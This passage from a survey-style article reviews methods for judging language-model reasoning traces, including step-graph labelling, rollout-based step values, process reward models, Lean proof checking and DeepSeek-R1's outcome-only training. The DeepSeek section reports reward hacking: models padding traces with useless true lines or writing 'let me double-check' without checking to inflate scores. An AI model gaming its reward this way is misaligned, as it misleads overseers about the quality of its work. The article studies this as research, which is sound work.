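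A judge who traces back only from the final answer can miss such a slip, because the answer doesn't use the line of thought that the slip led the model to abandon. The judge also has to trace back from every rejection and check what it rests on. Many abandoned lines end in a rejection, so the wide reading is stricter than it first appears. The errors left to forgive are mostly those that the model fixed before deciding anything, as in step 2, and those in side remarks that no decision used. Sometimes a model drifts to another approach without saying why. The judge then has no grounds to check, but the lack of a stated reason is a poor basis for assuming that the decision was right.

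The 2026 *ReasoningFlow* study examined traces from three open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It found that 79.6% of faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% carried through to a wrong one. The 79.6% could include errors that made a model drop a good hypothesis, since the abandoned line supplied nothing to the answer. A judge that ignored most errors because of these figures could therefore miss some that steered the search away from an answer.

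There is little direct evidence on how often models reject good hypotheses. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues looked at steps on which a model later commented and had another model judge whether those steps were correct. The judge found 78.1% of steps correct when the comment was positive, 66.2% when it was uncertain, and 45.6% when it was negative. A model's doubts are therefore informative, but nearly half of the steps it doubted were judged correct. Doubting a step isn't the same as abandoning a hypothesis, since a model may well voice a doubt, check the step, and carry on. Still, anyone who treats a model's doubt as proof that a step is wrong will discard a lot of correct work.

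The results were better when the models went further and explicitly corrected an earlier statement. Of the replacement steps, 84% were correct, compared with 64% of the originals, and 20% fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Corrections therefore deserve more trust on average than the statements they replace, although 16% of them were wrong.

### Finding the choice points

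To use either reading, a judge has to know where the choices are. The 2026 *ReasoningFlow* scheme finds them by turning the trace into a graph. It divides the text into sentences or parts of sentences and gives each a role, such as planning, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. It then labels the links between them, such as an inference from a premise, a switch from one plan to an alternative, or a check or contradiction of an earlier step. In the puzzle trace, the guess would be an assumption, the retraction would contradict the false subtraction, and the commitment would be a conclusion with links leading back through the algebra to the question.

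In such a graph, proof by contradiction appears as an assumption that later reasoning contradicts, and working through cases appears as a series of assumptions. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found 161 contradiction patterns and 2,514 casework patterns in 1,260 traces, split about evenly among five models, two of which were not reasoning models. Together the patterns covered 41.9% of the assumptions, so more than half belonged to neither.

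People can apply the scheme consistently. On 31 traces labelled by hand, agreement between annotators was 0.89 for roles and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models are less accurate on links than on roles. Against the hand-labelled traces, the best automatic labeller reached an F1 score of 0.87 for roles but only 0.65 for links. When the researchers instead corrected 30 automatically generated graphs by hand, the links scored 0.87, but correcting a draft is usually a more lenient test than labelling from scratch.

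The wide reading depends on the links between steps, and errors in them accumulate along a chain. Suppose a labeller finds each link with probability $r$, independently of the others. A premise that reaches the choice through a single chain of $L$ links stays connected with probability $r^L$. If $r = 0.87$, this probability is about 0.50 for five links and 0.25 for ten. Steps in these graphs have, on average, fewer than about two incoming links, so there often won't be another route. A judge who relied on such a graph could excuse an error that affected the choice because the labeller had missed a link connecting the two.

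Any such graph is also limited to describing how the text presents its argument. When the researchers measured how much hiding one step changed the model's predictions for a later one, the result predicted the links no better than picking the nearest steps. A model may also have settled on its answer well before stating it, and labels can't show that.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler labels, taken from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems that Schoenfeld developed in the 1980s from videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. Each sentence gets one of eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. A sentence is labelled "monitor" if the model is taking stock of how the work is going ("this is getting messy"), and "verify" if it is testing a particular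 result. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models. In a sample that people also labelled, it agreed with them on 86% of sentences.

These labels show where a model stops exploring and starts answering, which is roughly where it makes its choices. Unlike ReasoningFlow's links, they don't record which hypothesis a sentence is about, so a judge can't use them to find which earlier steps a choice relies on. ARBOR's labels for assuming, verifying and pruning come with a tree of what the model has established, and they fall between the two in how much they show about what a choice relies on.

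### Asking the model what it has so far

A judge can avoid labelling by asking the model for its current solution. The *interwhen* system does this at regular intervals, such as every few paragraphs. It copies the trace so far, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking, and has the model state its partial solution in a fixed format, while the original trace continues. If a checker finds a fault in the partial solution, the system returns the original trace to the point where it made the copy, inserts a description of the fault, and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

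The content of the check depends on the task. In the Game of 24, where the model has to make 24 from four given numbers, a program tests the arithmetic expression that the model currently favours. In a maze, the model lists its moves and turns so far, and a program replays them to see whether any goes through a wall. With Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model, Bhat and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

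| Task | Ordinary reasoning | Best of four, perfect choice | *interwhen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5 | 91.2 | 98.6 |
| Map positions | 74.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| Hardest logic grids | 79.2 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| Writing code in Lean | 56.1 | 74.6 | 71.6 |

"Best of four, perfect choice" counts a problem as solved if any of four separate attempts is right, so it is the upper limit for any method of choosing among them. It uses about four times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, while *interwhen* used between 0.6 and 1.5 times as many on these tasks. According to the paper's summary, *interwhen* improves on ordinary reasoning by up to 15 percentage points. With a second model, QwQ-32B, the gain on Lean code was 19.6 points.

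The results across tasks are decent evidence for the wide reading over the narrow one. In the Game of 24, the logic grids and the code, the checker tests only the candidate solution, which roughly matches the narrow reading. In the maze and map tasks, it tests the moves or claims on which the answer will rest, which is closer to the wide reading. *interwhen* beat even a perfect choice among four attempts only in those two tasks, and Bhat and colleagues conclude that checking the process helps most when it covers something the final check doesn't. However, the tasks differ in other ways too, and with QwQ-32B the advantage held for the maps (85.0% against 81.4%) but not for the maze (87.8% against 94.7%).

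The argument from exploration points to a drawback of polling. The system requests the current solution at fixed intervals, whether or not the model is deciding anything. It can therefore miss a hypothesis that the model adopts and drops between two polls, or mistake a trial for a commitment. For example, a model working on a logic grid might assume that the cat owner lives in the second house in order to refute that assumption. If the system polls the model at that moment, the checker may report that the current assignment contradicts the clues, and the system may interrupt a sound refutation.

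### What goes with a right answer

If choices are what matter, traces that succeed should differ from traces that fail in how the model handles its hypotheses. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, offer the broadest test so far. Abduction is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it, as in diagnosing a disease or finding the cause of a computer failure. The benchmark brings together 27 sets of such tasks. For those that supply all the evidence at once, the researchers asked models to write out their reasoning, and another model scored the resulting traces on thirteen measures. Averages for three of the stronger models were:

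| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Correct traces | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of helpful steps | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Right hypothesis still under consideration | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Use of the available evidence | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing hypotheses | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Diversity of hypotheses | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Point of commitment to a hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The top two rows support the argument less than they first appear to. Salimi and colleagues warn that the judge scored both measures against the known answer, so the gaps partly reflect which traces were correct. A trace that ends with the right hypothesis must have considered it at some point. The gaps in the use of evidence and the comparison of hypotheses don't have this problem, but they are far smaller. They fit the idea that success depends on weighing hypotheses well about as well as they fit the idea that careful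 reasoning is better throughout. The researchers also had no systematic check on how good their judge was.

Another finding counts against judging only choices. Failed traces contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model chose a hypothesis. A judge who looked only at choices would miss this earliest sign of trouble, although the wide reading might catch it if the eventual choice rested on one of the contradictory claims.

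The benchmark also shows how a model can fail by never reconsidering. In one task, it had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. It moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only 7 episodes, and from right to wrong in 2. It made few false rejections, but it rarely rejected any hypothesis. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning as far as possible for this task, so full reasoning models might revise more. Even so, a judge who examines only the points where a model changes its mind would find almost nothing to assess in these episodes, most of which ended in the wrong answer. The judge therefore also has to treat keeping a hypothesis when new evidence arrives as a choice.

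Choosing well also doesn't help a model that never thinks of the right hypothesis. In a task about everyday events, scores averaged 84.5% when models picked the better of the supplied explanations and 38.2% when they had to write one. Some of that gap comes from how performance is measured, since a model can pick correctly by luck and a judge may reject a good explanation that differs from the reference. But the gap is large enough that many failures could happen before the model has any hypotheses to choose from.

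Li, Fan and colleagues used the labels from *Schoenfeld's Anatomy* to predict which of 500 traces, from five open reasoning models, had reached the right answer. In their statistical model, moving from exploring to monitoring (coefficient +0.41) or to analysing (+0.31) was associated with right answers. Moving straight from exploring to answering (-0.41) was associated with wrong answers, as one would expect if a hasty commitment is the mistake that matters.

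Moving from exploring to verifying was also associated with wrong answers (-0.45). The researchers suggest that these models were testing ideas before forming a definite hypothesis. If so, models can check too early, which supports waiting to check until a hypothesis is chosen. However, this is only a suggestion, and the study examined models checking their own work, not an outside judge. The strongest sign of failure was a large share of exploring (-0.54), and hard problems probably cause both long exploration and wrong answers.

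### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the clearest practical case of checking a conclusion and everything behind it while ignoring the search. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and of the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every inference, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends also running independently written checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

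On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files through the kernel without an error. A second checker then went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. This is the wide reading carried out in full, tracing back from the conclusion and checking everything it relies on.

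The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, based on checks run on an export of the finished text. The checks did not cover the search for the proof, so any ideas Alpöge and Claude tried and dropped, and any mistakes they made in trying them, had no bearing on the verdict.

The communities also confirmed that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis, not just a similar statement. This checks the commitment itself, which checking the steps can't do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, illustrates this with a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post reports that 290 theorems had accompanying Lean code, and that for around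 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed could have assumed so.

Checking Lean proofs has advantages over judging ordinary traces. Each result's dependencies are explicit in the code, so nobody has to guess, and the checkers very rarely accept a false step. False rejections also do less damage. If Claude wrongly gave up on a promising approach, that wasted time but couldn't make the finished proof false, because a proof can be valid even if its author overlooked other approaches.

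In an argument by elimination, however, the rejections are among the premises, so someone has to check them. A doctor who misreads a test and rules out the right disease may go on to find reasonable evidence for another one. A model that solves the puzzle by striking out eight of the nine candidates relies on its rejections in the same way. And when a search for a proof fails, Lean has no finished proof to check, so anyone who wants to know what went wrong has to read the false starts in the trace.

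## The case for scoring steps by the chance of success

One way to score a step is to compare how often rollouts (fresh completions of the trace) succeed when they start just before it and just after it. Unlike checking whether a step is valid or a choice was sound, this doesn't require anyone to read the step and judge it. By this measure, the false subtraction in the two-digit puzzle is bad only to the extent that it lowers the success rate, and nobody has to decide whether the guess of 27 "follows" from anything.

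### Value and advantage

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. Let $s_t$ be the question together with all the steps before step $t$, let $a_t$ be step $t$ itself, and let $r$ be 1 if the finished trace succeeds and 0 if it fails. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use these definitions:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

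The value $V$ is the chance of success before a step, the Q-value $Q$ is the chance after it, and the advantage $A$ is $Q - V$. A step only adds text to the trace, so the Q-value of one step is the value before the next step. The advantages therefore add up to the change in value over the whole trace.

Nobody can compute these chances exactly, so evaluators estimate them with rollouts. If $k$ of $N$ rollouts from a point succeed, the estimated chance is $k/N$. The estimate is rough when $N$ is small. With eight rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, its standard error is about 0.18.

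Suppose a model solves the puzzle 80% of the time from the bare question. With invented values for the rest of the trace, the scores might be:

| Step | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guess of 27 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2. False subtraction | 0.7 | -0.1 |
| 3. Retraction | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 4. Algebra | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 5. Solving for the digits | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6. Commitment to 36 | 1.0 | 0 |

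The false subtraction scores −0.1 because a few more rollouts now end with the wrong answer, 27, and the retraction scores +0.1. The algebra scores +0.2. Steps 5 and 6 score 0, even though the trace would have no answer without them, because every rollout from the end of step 4 already reaches the correct answer.

### Labels without labellers

OpenAI's 800,000 human labels had shown that step scores could help to select answers, but few other groups could afford to collect so many. Later in 2023, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it. The paper defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

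A second model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from the end of the step. If its answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the step can get either of two labels:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}.$$

The soft label is the estimated value. The hard label records only whether success is still possible. In the puzzle, the false subtraction in step 2 has a soft label of about 0.7. Its hard label is almost certain to be 1, which marks the step as good, because the chance that all eight rollouts fail is less than one in ten thousand.

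Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions using a seven-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found that soft labels made no substantial difference to how well it selected answers.

To check the labels, they marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a larger completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More rollouts made them less accurate, because each one gives a bad step another chance to pass. If a model recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of passing with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem, and moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

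Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time when choosing from 256 solutions to each MATH problem by LLaMA2-70B, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for choosing the most common answer. It also beat a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. But that comparison favored Math-Shepherd because it had four times as much data, and because the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the models in the test.

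One of the paper's examples shows how such a PRM can give an incorrect step a high score. In a Hungarian exam question, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that Math-Shepherd preferred gives the sum of the first six terms, as printed, as $108 + 30d$ instead of $108 + 15d$, where $d$ is the common difference. Math-Shepherd scored this step 0.85, and the solution reached the right answer. The error needn't affect the answer, because equal sums mean that the seventh term is zero, whatever the first six add up to. So 0.85 is a reasonable forecast of success, although a judge of validity should reject the step.

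### Credit for progress

A step's high value may be due more to the steps before it than to the step itself. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should include its advantage. They also reject the assumption that the score should measure mathematical correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. In their view, a score meant to help the model find answers should reward progress wherever it occurs.

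Their example uses beam search, in which a program keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and keeps only the best results. One step starts from a promising partial solution and lowers its chance of success by 0.05. Another starts from a less promising one and raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking the results by Q-value keeps the first and discards the second, even though only the second step made progress. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the advantage to the Q-value, so that the ranking reflects both how promising a solution is and whether its latest step helped. In their tests, this kind of search was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. They also used advantages as rewards in reinforcement learning.

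### Two self-checks that look alike

Du and colleagues have made the most careful measurements so far of which steps matter and whether a reader can identify them. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school exercises to competition questions. Three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model whose extended reasoning ("thinking mode") can be switched off, wrote ten responses to each problem with thinking off. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, also answered problems from three of the benchmarks with thinking on. The researchers split every response into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts at each step.

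They mostly measured what they call self-advantage, which counts a rollout as a success if it ends in the same answer as the original response, whether or not that answer is right. This shows which steps led the model to its answer. When the original answer is right, self-advantage is the same as the ordinary advantage.

Even 50 rollouts per step are too few to judge each step separately. The researchers would have needed about 392 rollouts at each point to reliably detect a change of 0.1 between two neighbouring points. Instead, they assumed that the value stays level for a while and then jumps, and used a changepoint algorithm to find the jumps. The algorithm pools all the rollouts in each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the value jumped by more than 0.1 there and the jump can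 be traced to that step alone.

The team identified consequential steps using half the rollouts and checked them against the other half. The check confirmed 97% to 99% of these steps, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps flagged by testing each one separately. The method is less reliable when change is gradual. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the increase to a single step 81% of the time. Such gradual increases seem to be uncommon in the real data, though they are more frequent with thinking on.

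In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model twice raised the possibility of an error in its work. It first suggested checking the problem setup again, which changed nothing. Later, it questioned the coordinates it had given to point A. This exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%.

Few steps had such an effect. For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on. In right answers, steps that expressed doubt or reconsidered an assumption were among the most likely to matter. In wrong answers, the consequential step was most often the one that stated the final answer, which suggests that the model sometimes made up an answer at the end instead of working towards it.

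With thinking switched on, the share of responses in which a right answer was more likely than not at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This goes beyond what they measured, because a rollout from the first step includes all the thinking the model does afterwards. A high value there shows that the model can reliably solve the problem, but it may still need the reasoning to do so. In the puzzle, for example, the value is 0.8 before the model has done any work. The result does show that the gain from thinking came mostly from problems on which the model was reliable throughout, and much less from large recoveries halfway through.

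The method can also show when the written reasoning makes little difference to the answer. The researchers asked the smallest model, with thinking on, whether the writers of 100 online posts were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In the example the researchers show, nearly every rollout gave the expert's answer from the first step on.

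### What a reader can recover

Rollouts are useful because judge models struggle to identify the steps that matter by reading them, at least in a test by Du and colleagues. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked how much the step had changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer. They then scored the judges by how well their ratings ranked consequential steps above others. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a judge with perfect knowledge would score only about 0.6, because the labels come from noisy rollouts.

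Training helped, mainly on responses with wrong answers. The team fine-tuned models on the rollout data to predict values, and used the change in predicted value between neighbouring steps as the predicted advantage. These critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, about half of what was achievable, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in right answers.

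Some of this gap may arise because the step that states a wrong answer is often consequential and easy to recognise. The gap also depends on the measure. When the researchers scored steps by their effect on the chance of a correct answer, the critics did worse overall, but their advantage over guessing was at least as large on right answers as on wrong ones. No judge or critic had more than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

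These results support measuring a step's effect rather than guessing it from the text, but they also raise a doubt about PRMs trained on rollouts. Like the critics, such a PRM has only the text as input. It may learn to recognise solutions that are going well, which is enough for best-of-N selection, without learning which steps made them go well.

Measuring every step directly takes a lot of compute. Running fifty rollouts at each step of a 300-step trace requires 15,000 completions. Yang and colleagues labelled nearly a million steps of shorter solutions with eight rollouts per step, and report that this took about 23,040 hours on A100 processors, or roughly 83 seconds per step.

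### When a false step looks good

A model can reach the right answer after a false step by correcting itself, or miss it after a sound step by making a later mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that training on rollout labels produces a value model, which predicts success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. They used ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection to compare PRMs trained on three kinds of labels. The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error with the share of error-free ones that it accepts.

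| Source of the labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding errors and, by a small margin, the best for selecting answers, as one would expect if they measure the chance of success. None of the three PRMs beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time, so the table is stronger evidence of a difference in what the labels measure than of their usefulness for selection.

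Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the solutions in which rollouts and a judge model agree on where the first error is. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, instead tries to repair the labels, on the principle that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. The judge model described earlier, which looks for later corrections, checks each rollout that reaches the right answer. If the rollout got there by revising the step, it no longer counts as a success for that step. In the puzzle, a rollout that redoes 72 - 27 and gets 45 would stop counting in favour of the false subtraction. A rollout that leaves the error uncorrected but finds 36 by algebra would still count, and with hard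 labels one such rollout is enough to make the step "good".

This filter can't help a sound step whose rollouts all failed, so a second stage trains a PRM on the filtered labels and uses it to score the same steps. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the cycle repeats with lower thresholds. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. GPT-4o scored 61.9 without any such training.

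In one example, a solution gets a wrong answer because it treats 481, which is 13 times 37, as prime. The PRM trained on plain rollouts scored that step 88.9 out of 100, while the final PRM scored it 35.8. In another example, the first PRM scored a correct conversion from base 3 at 40.3, and the final PRM scored it at 89.1.

The repaired labels are clearly better as labels of validity. But for measuring a step's effect, the original value of 0.7 for the false subtraction is correct, since the model recovers that often. The step lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, so its advantage is already negative. The hard label hides this drop because it turns both values into 1.

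### Whose chance of success?

The value of a step also depends on which model completes the trace. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completers with human labels of the first error. On questions that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to mark the error too early, because it failed even from sound steps. A stronger completer's labels often marked the error too late on questions it usually solved, because it could recover from mistakes until several had accumulated.

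Ding and colleagues correct for this by dividing a step's value by the completer's success rate on the bare question, with a maximum of 1. If the completer succeeds 80% of the time on the puzzle and 70% after the false subtraction, the step gets 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. A completer half as good would succeed 40% and 35% of the time, which gives the same score. But this works only if a weaker completer does worse by the same proportion everywhere, and it may be much worse at noticing a false subtraction than at algebra. Together with other changes to the labels and training, the correction raised the ProcessBench score of a PRM from 19.9 to 59.1, with rollouts from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

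Using the strongest completer doesn't solve the problem. Setlur and colleagues point out that a completer that succeeds from every step gives each one an advantage of zero, as does one that always fails. A leading model today would presumably solve the puzzle from every point in the trace, so we would learn nothing about the subtraction from its rollouts. The researchers recommend a completer whose success varies with the steps the original model writes, and find that it can even be a weaker model than the original.

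Du and colleagues avoid the choice by having each model complete its own traces. The scores then depend on that model, which isn't a flaw if the aim is to learn what a step did for it. But the scores go out of date when the model improves, and they can't be used to judge the step in general.

### Useful but invalid

Even a perfectly measured advantage can reward a worthless step. The "27 is 3 cubed" step would have gained the same 0.2 as the algebra. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how each part of a trace changes the chance of a correct completion, and reports similar cases in real traces. Sometimes the model makes a lucky guess with no relevant justification before it. The chance can also fall during a tangent, or jump where a human reader struggles to see why.

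*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates usefulness from validity more sharply by testing models trained on synthetic grade-school problems whose traces a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training.

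Conversely, Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a logical expression that it can solve from any point. A step that works out one part of the expression may be necessary to the argument, but its advantage is zero because every rollout would have worked out that part anyway. They accept this result because the step doesn't change the model's chance of success. But that change is the wrong measure for someone who wants to learn from the solution or check it.

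Scoring by the chance of a correct answer also requires knowing the answer or having a program that can check answers. Self-advantage needs neither, but it scores a step that commits the model to a wrong answer as highly as one that commits it to the right answer.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

Some researchers try to combine the search for errors with the forecast of success. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose Conditional Reward Modeling, in which the step scores multiply together to give the chance of a right answer. They assume that a failed trace at some step enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer. Let $h(t)$ be the chance that this happens at step $t$, given that it hasn't happened before. The chance $S(t)$ that the trace is still sound after step $t$, and the reward $r_t$ for that step, are

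$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

The rewards for a solution of $T$ steps add up to $\log S(T)$, where $S(T)$ is the estimated chance that the final answer is right. If $h$ is 0.01, 0.30 and 0.01 over three steps, the rewards are about -0.01, -0.36 and -0.01, and the estimated chance of a right answer is about 0.69. OpenAI's product rule also multiplies step scores, but it treats them as independent. In $S(T)$, each factor takes the earlier steps into account, so the product is a proper probability.

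Training raises $S(T)$ for solutions with right answers. For the others, it lowers $S(T)$ and teaches the model to identify the first wrong step, using Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. In best-of-128 selection on MATH problems with a small Qwen model, the method picked a right answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. In beam search with a larger model and 100 samples, its lead was wider, at 64.1% against 60.1%. Without the step labels, best-of-128 accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from taking the most common answer.

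The assumption about wrong states fits short solutions better than long traces. Since $S(t)$ can never rise, no reward can be above zero, and the retraction and the algebra in the puzzle can't earn the 0.1 and 0.2 they gained earlier. Because the puzzle trace ends in the right answer, training also pushes the model to treat the false subtraction as correct. If only mistakes the model can't recover from counted as wrong states, the assumption would hold, but the step scores would add little to a grade on the answer. A reasoning model can nearly always start again, so almost nothing before a wrong final answer would count as a wrong state.

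## The case for leaving the reasoning unscored

Every method so far scores the steps in some way. Some researchers would reward only the final answer, for three separate reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that scoring steps during training wasn't worth the effort. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts that the steps are reasoning at all. A large group of safety researchers wants to read the steps for signs of bad intentions, and fears that rewarding good-looking reasoning would hide those signs.

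### DeepSeek's practical objections

*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*, shows how far a model can get without step scores. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. It was rewarded only for correct final answers, for code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

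For each question the model writes 16 responses, which earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_{16}$. Training then makes response $i$ more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

This is also called an advantage, but it compares whole responses rather than the points before and after a step. Suppose 12 of 16 responses to the two-digit puzzle are right. Each right response gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about -1.73. The trace that guesses 27, gets the subtraction wrong and recovers gets +0.58 at every step, so training encourages the false subtraction as much as the algebra. The method can still work because false subtractions should appear more often in wrong responses than in right ones, and the difference adds up over many samples.

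DeepSeek also tried PRMs and gave up on them for training, partly because steps are hard to define in general reasoning. In one trace from R1-Zero's training, for example, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. It squares twice and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the first squaring. The interruption contains no mathematics, and it could be a step of its own, the end of the old attempt or the start of the new one.

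DeepSeek's next reason is that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and the same trace shows why. The quartic follows from the original equation, so a judge checking validity should accept it. But squaring can introduce false solutions. The quartic's four real roots sum to zero, and only one of them, $(\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$, solves the original equation. The quartic will lead to a mistake unless the model later discards the other three. DeepSeek adds that models may not label steps well enough, and that people can't label them at the scale required.

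The last reason was reward hacking. If a model's reward is the sum of its step scores, it can raise the total by adding true but useless lines such as "27 + 0 = 27". If the judge gives careful-sounding text higher scores, the model can learn to write "let me double-check" without checking anything. DeepSeek ran into a related problem when it used learned reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless. Longer training against them risked reward hacking, so the team used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. Retraining the judge whenever the model learns to exploit it takes compute and complicates the process.

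The team also tried scoring steps by their chance of success, using a tree search guided by a model that predicted this chance. They found it hard to train a predictor good enough for the reasoning model to keep improving.

These objections are narrower than is often assumed. *DeepSeek-R1* says PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it warns against concluding that step rewards can't work. It gives no measurements for the failed attempt, and other groups have since reported gains from step rewards. Leaving the reasoning unscored also requires a reliable way to check answers, which DeepSeek admits is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

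DeepSeek did score the reasoning of its finished model, R1. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though it slightly reduced performance. For prompts about safety, a reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning.

### Is the text reasoning?

Kambhampati peer-reviewed DeepSeek's Nature paper, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe its model in less human terms. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the whole field should do the same.

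They accept that models do better when they write intermediate tokens first. But they suggest, as a speculation, that the tokens work as an addition to the prompt. If $T$ is the task and $PA$ the added text, a useful addition is one for which

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA), T)) > \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T), T)),$$

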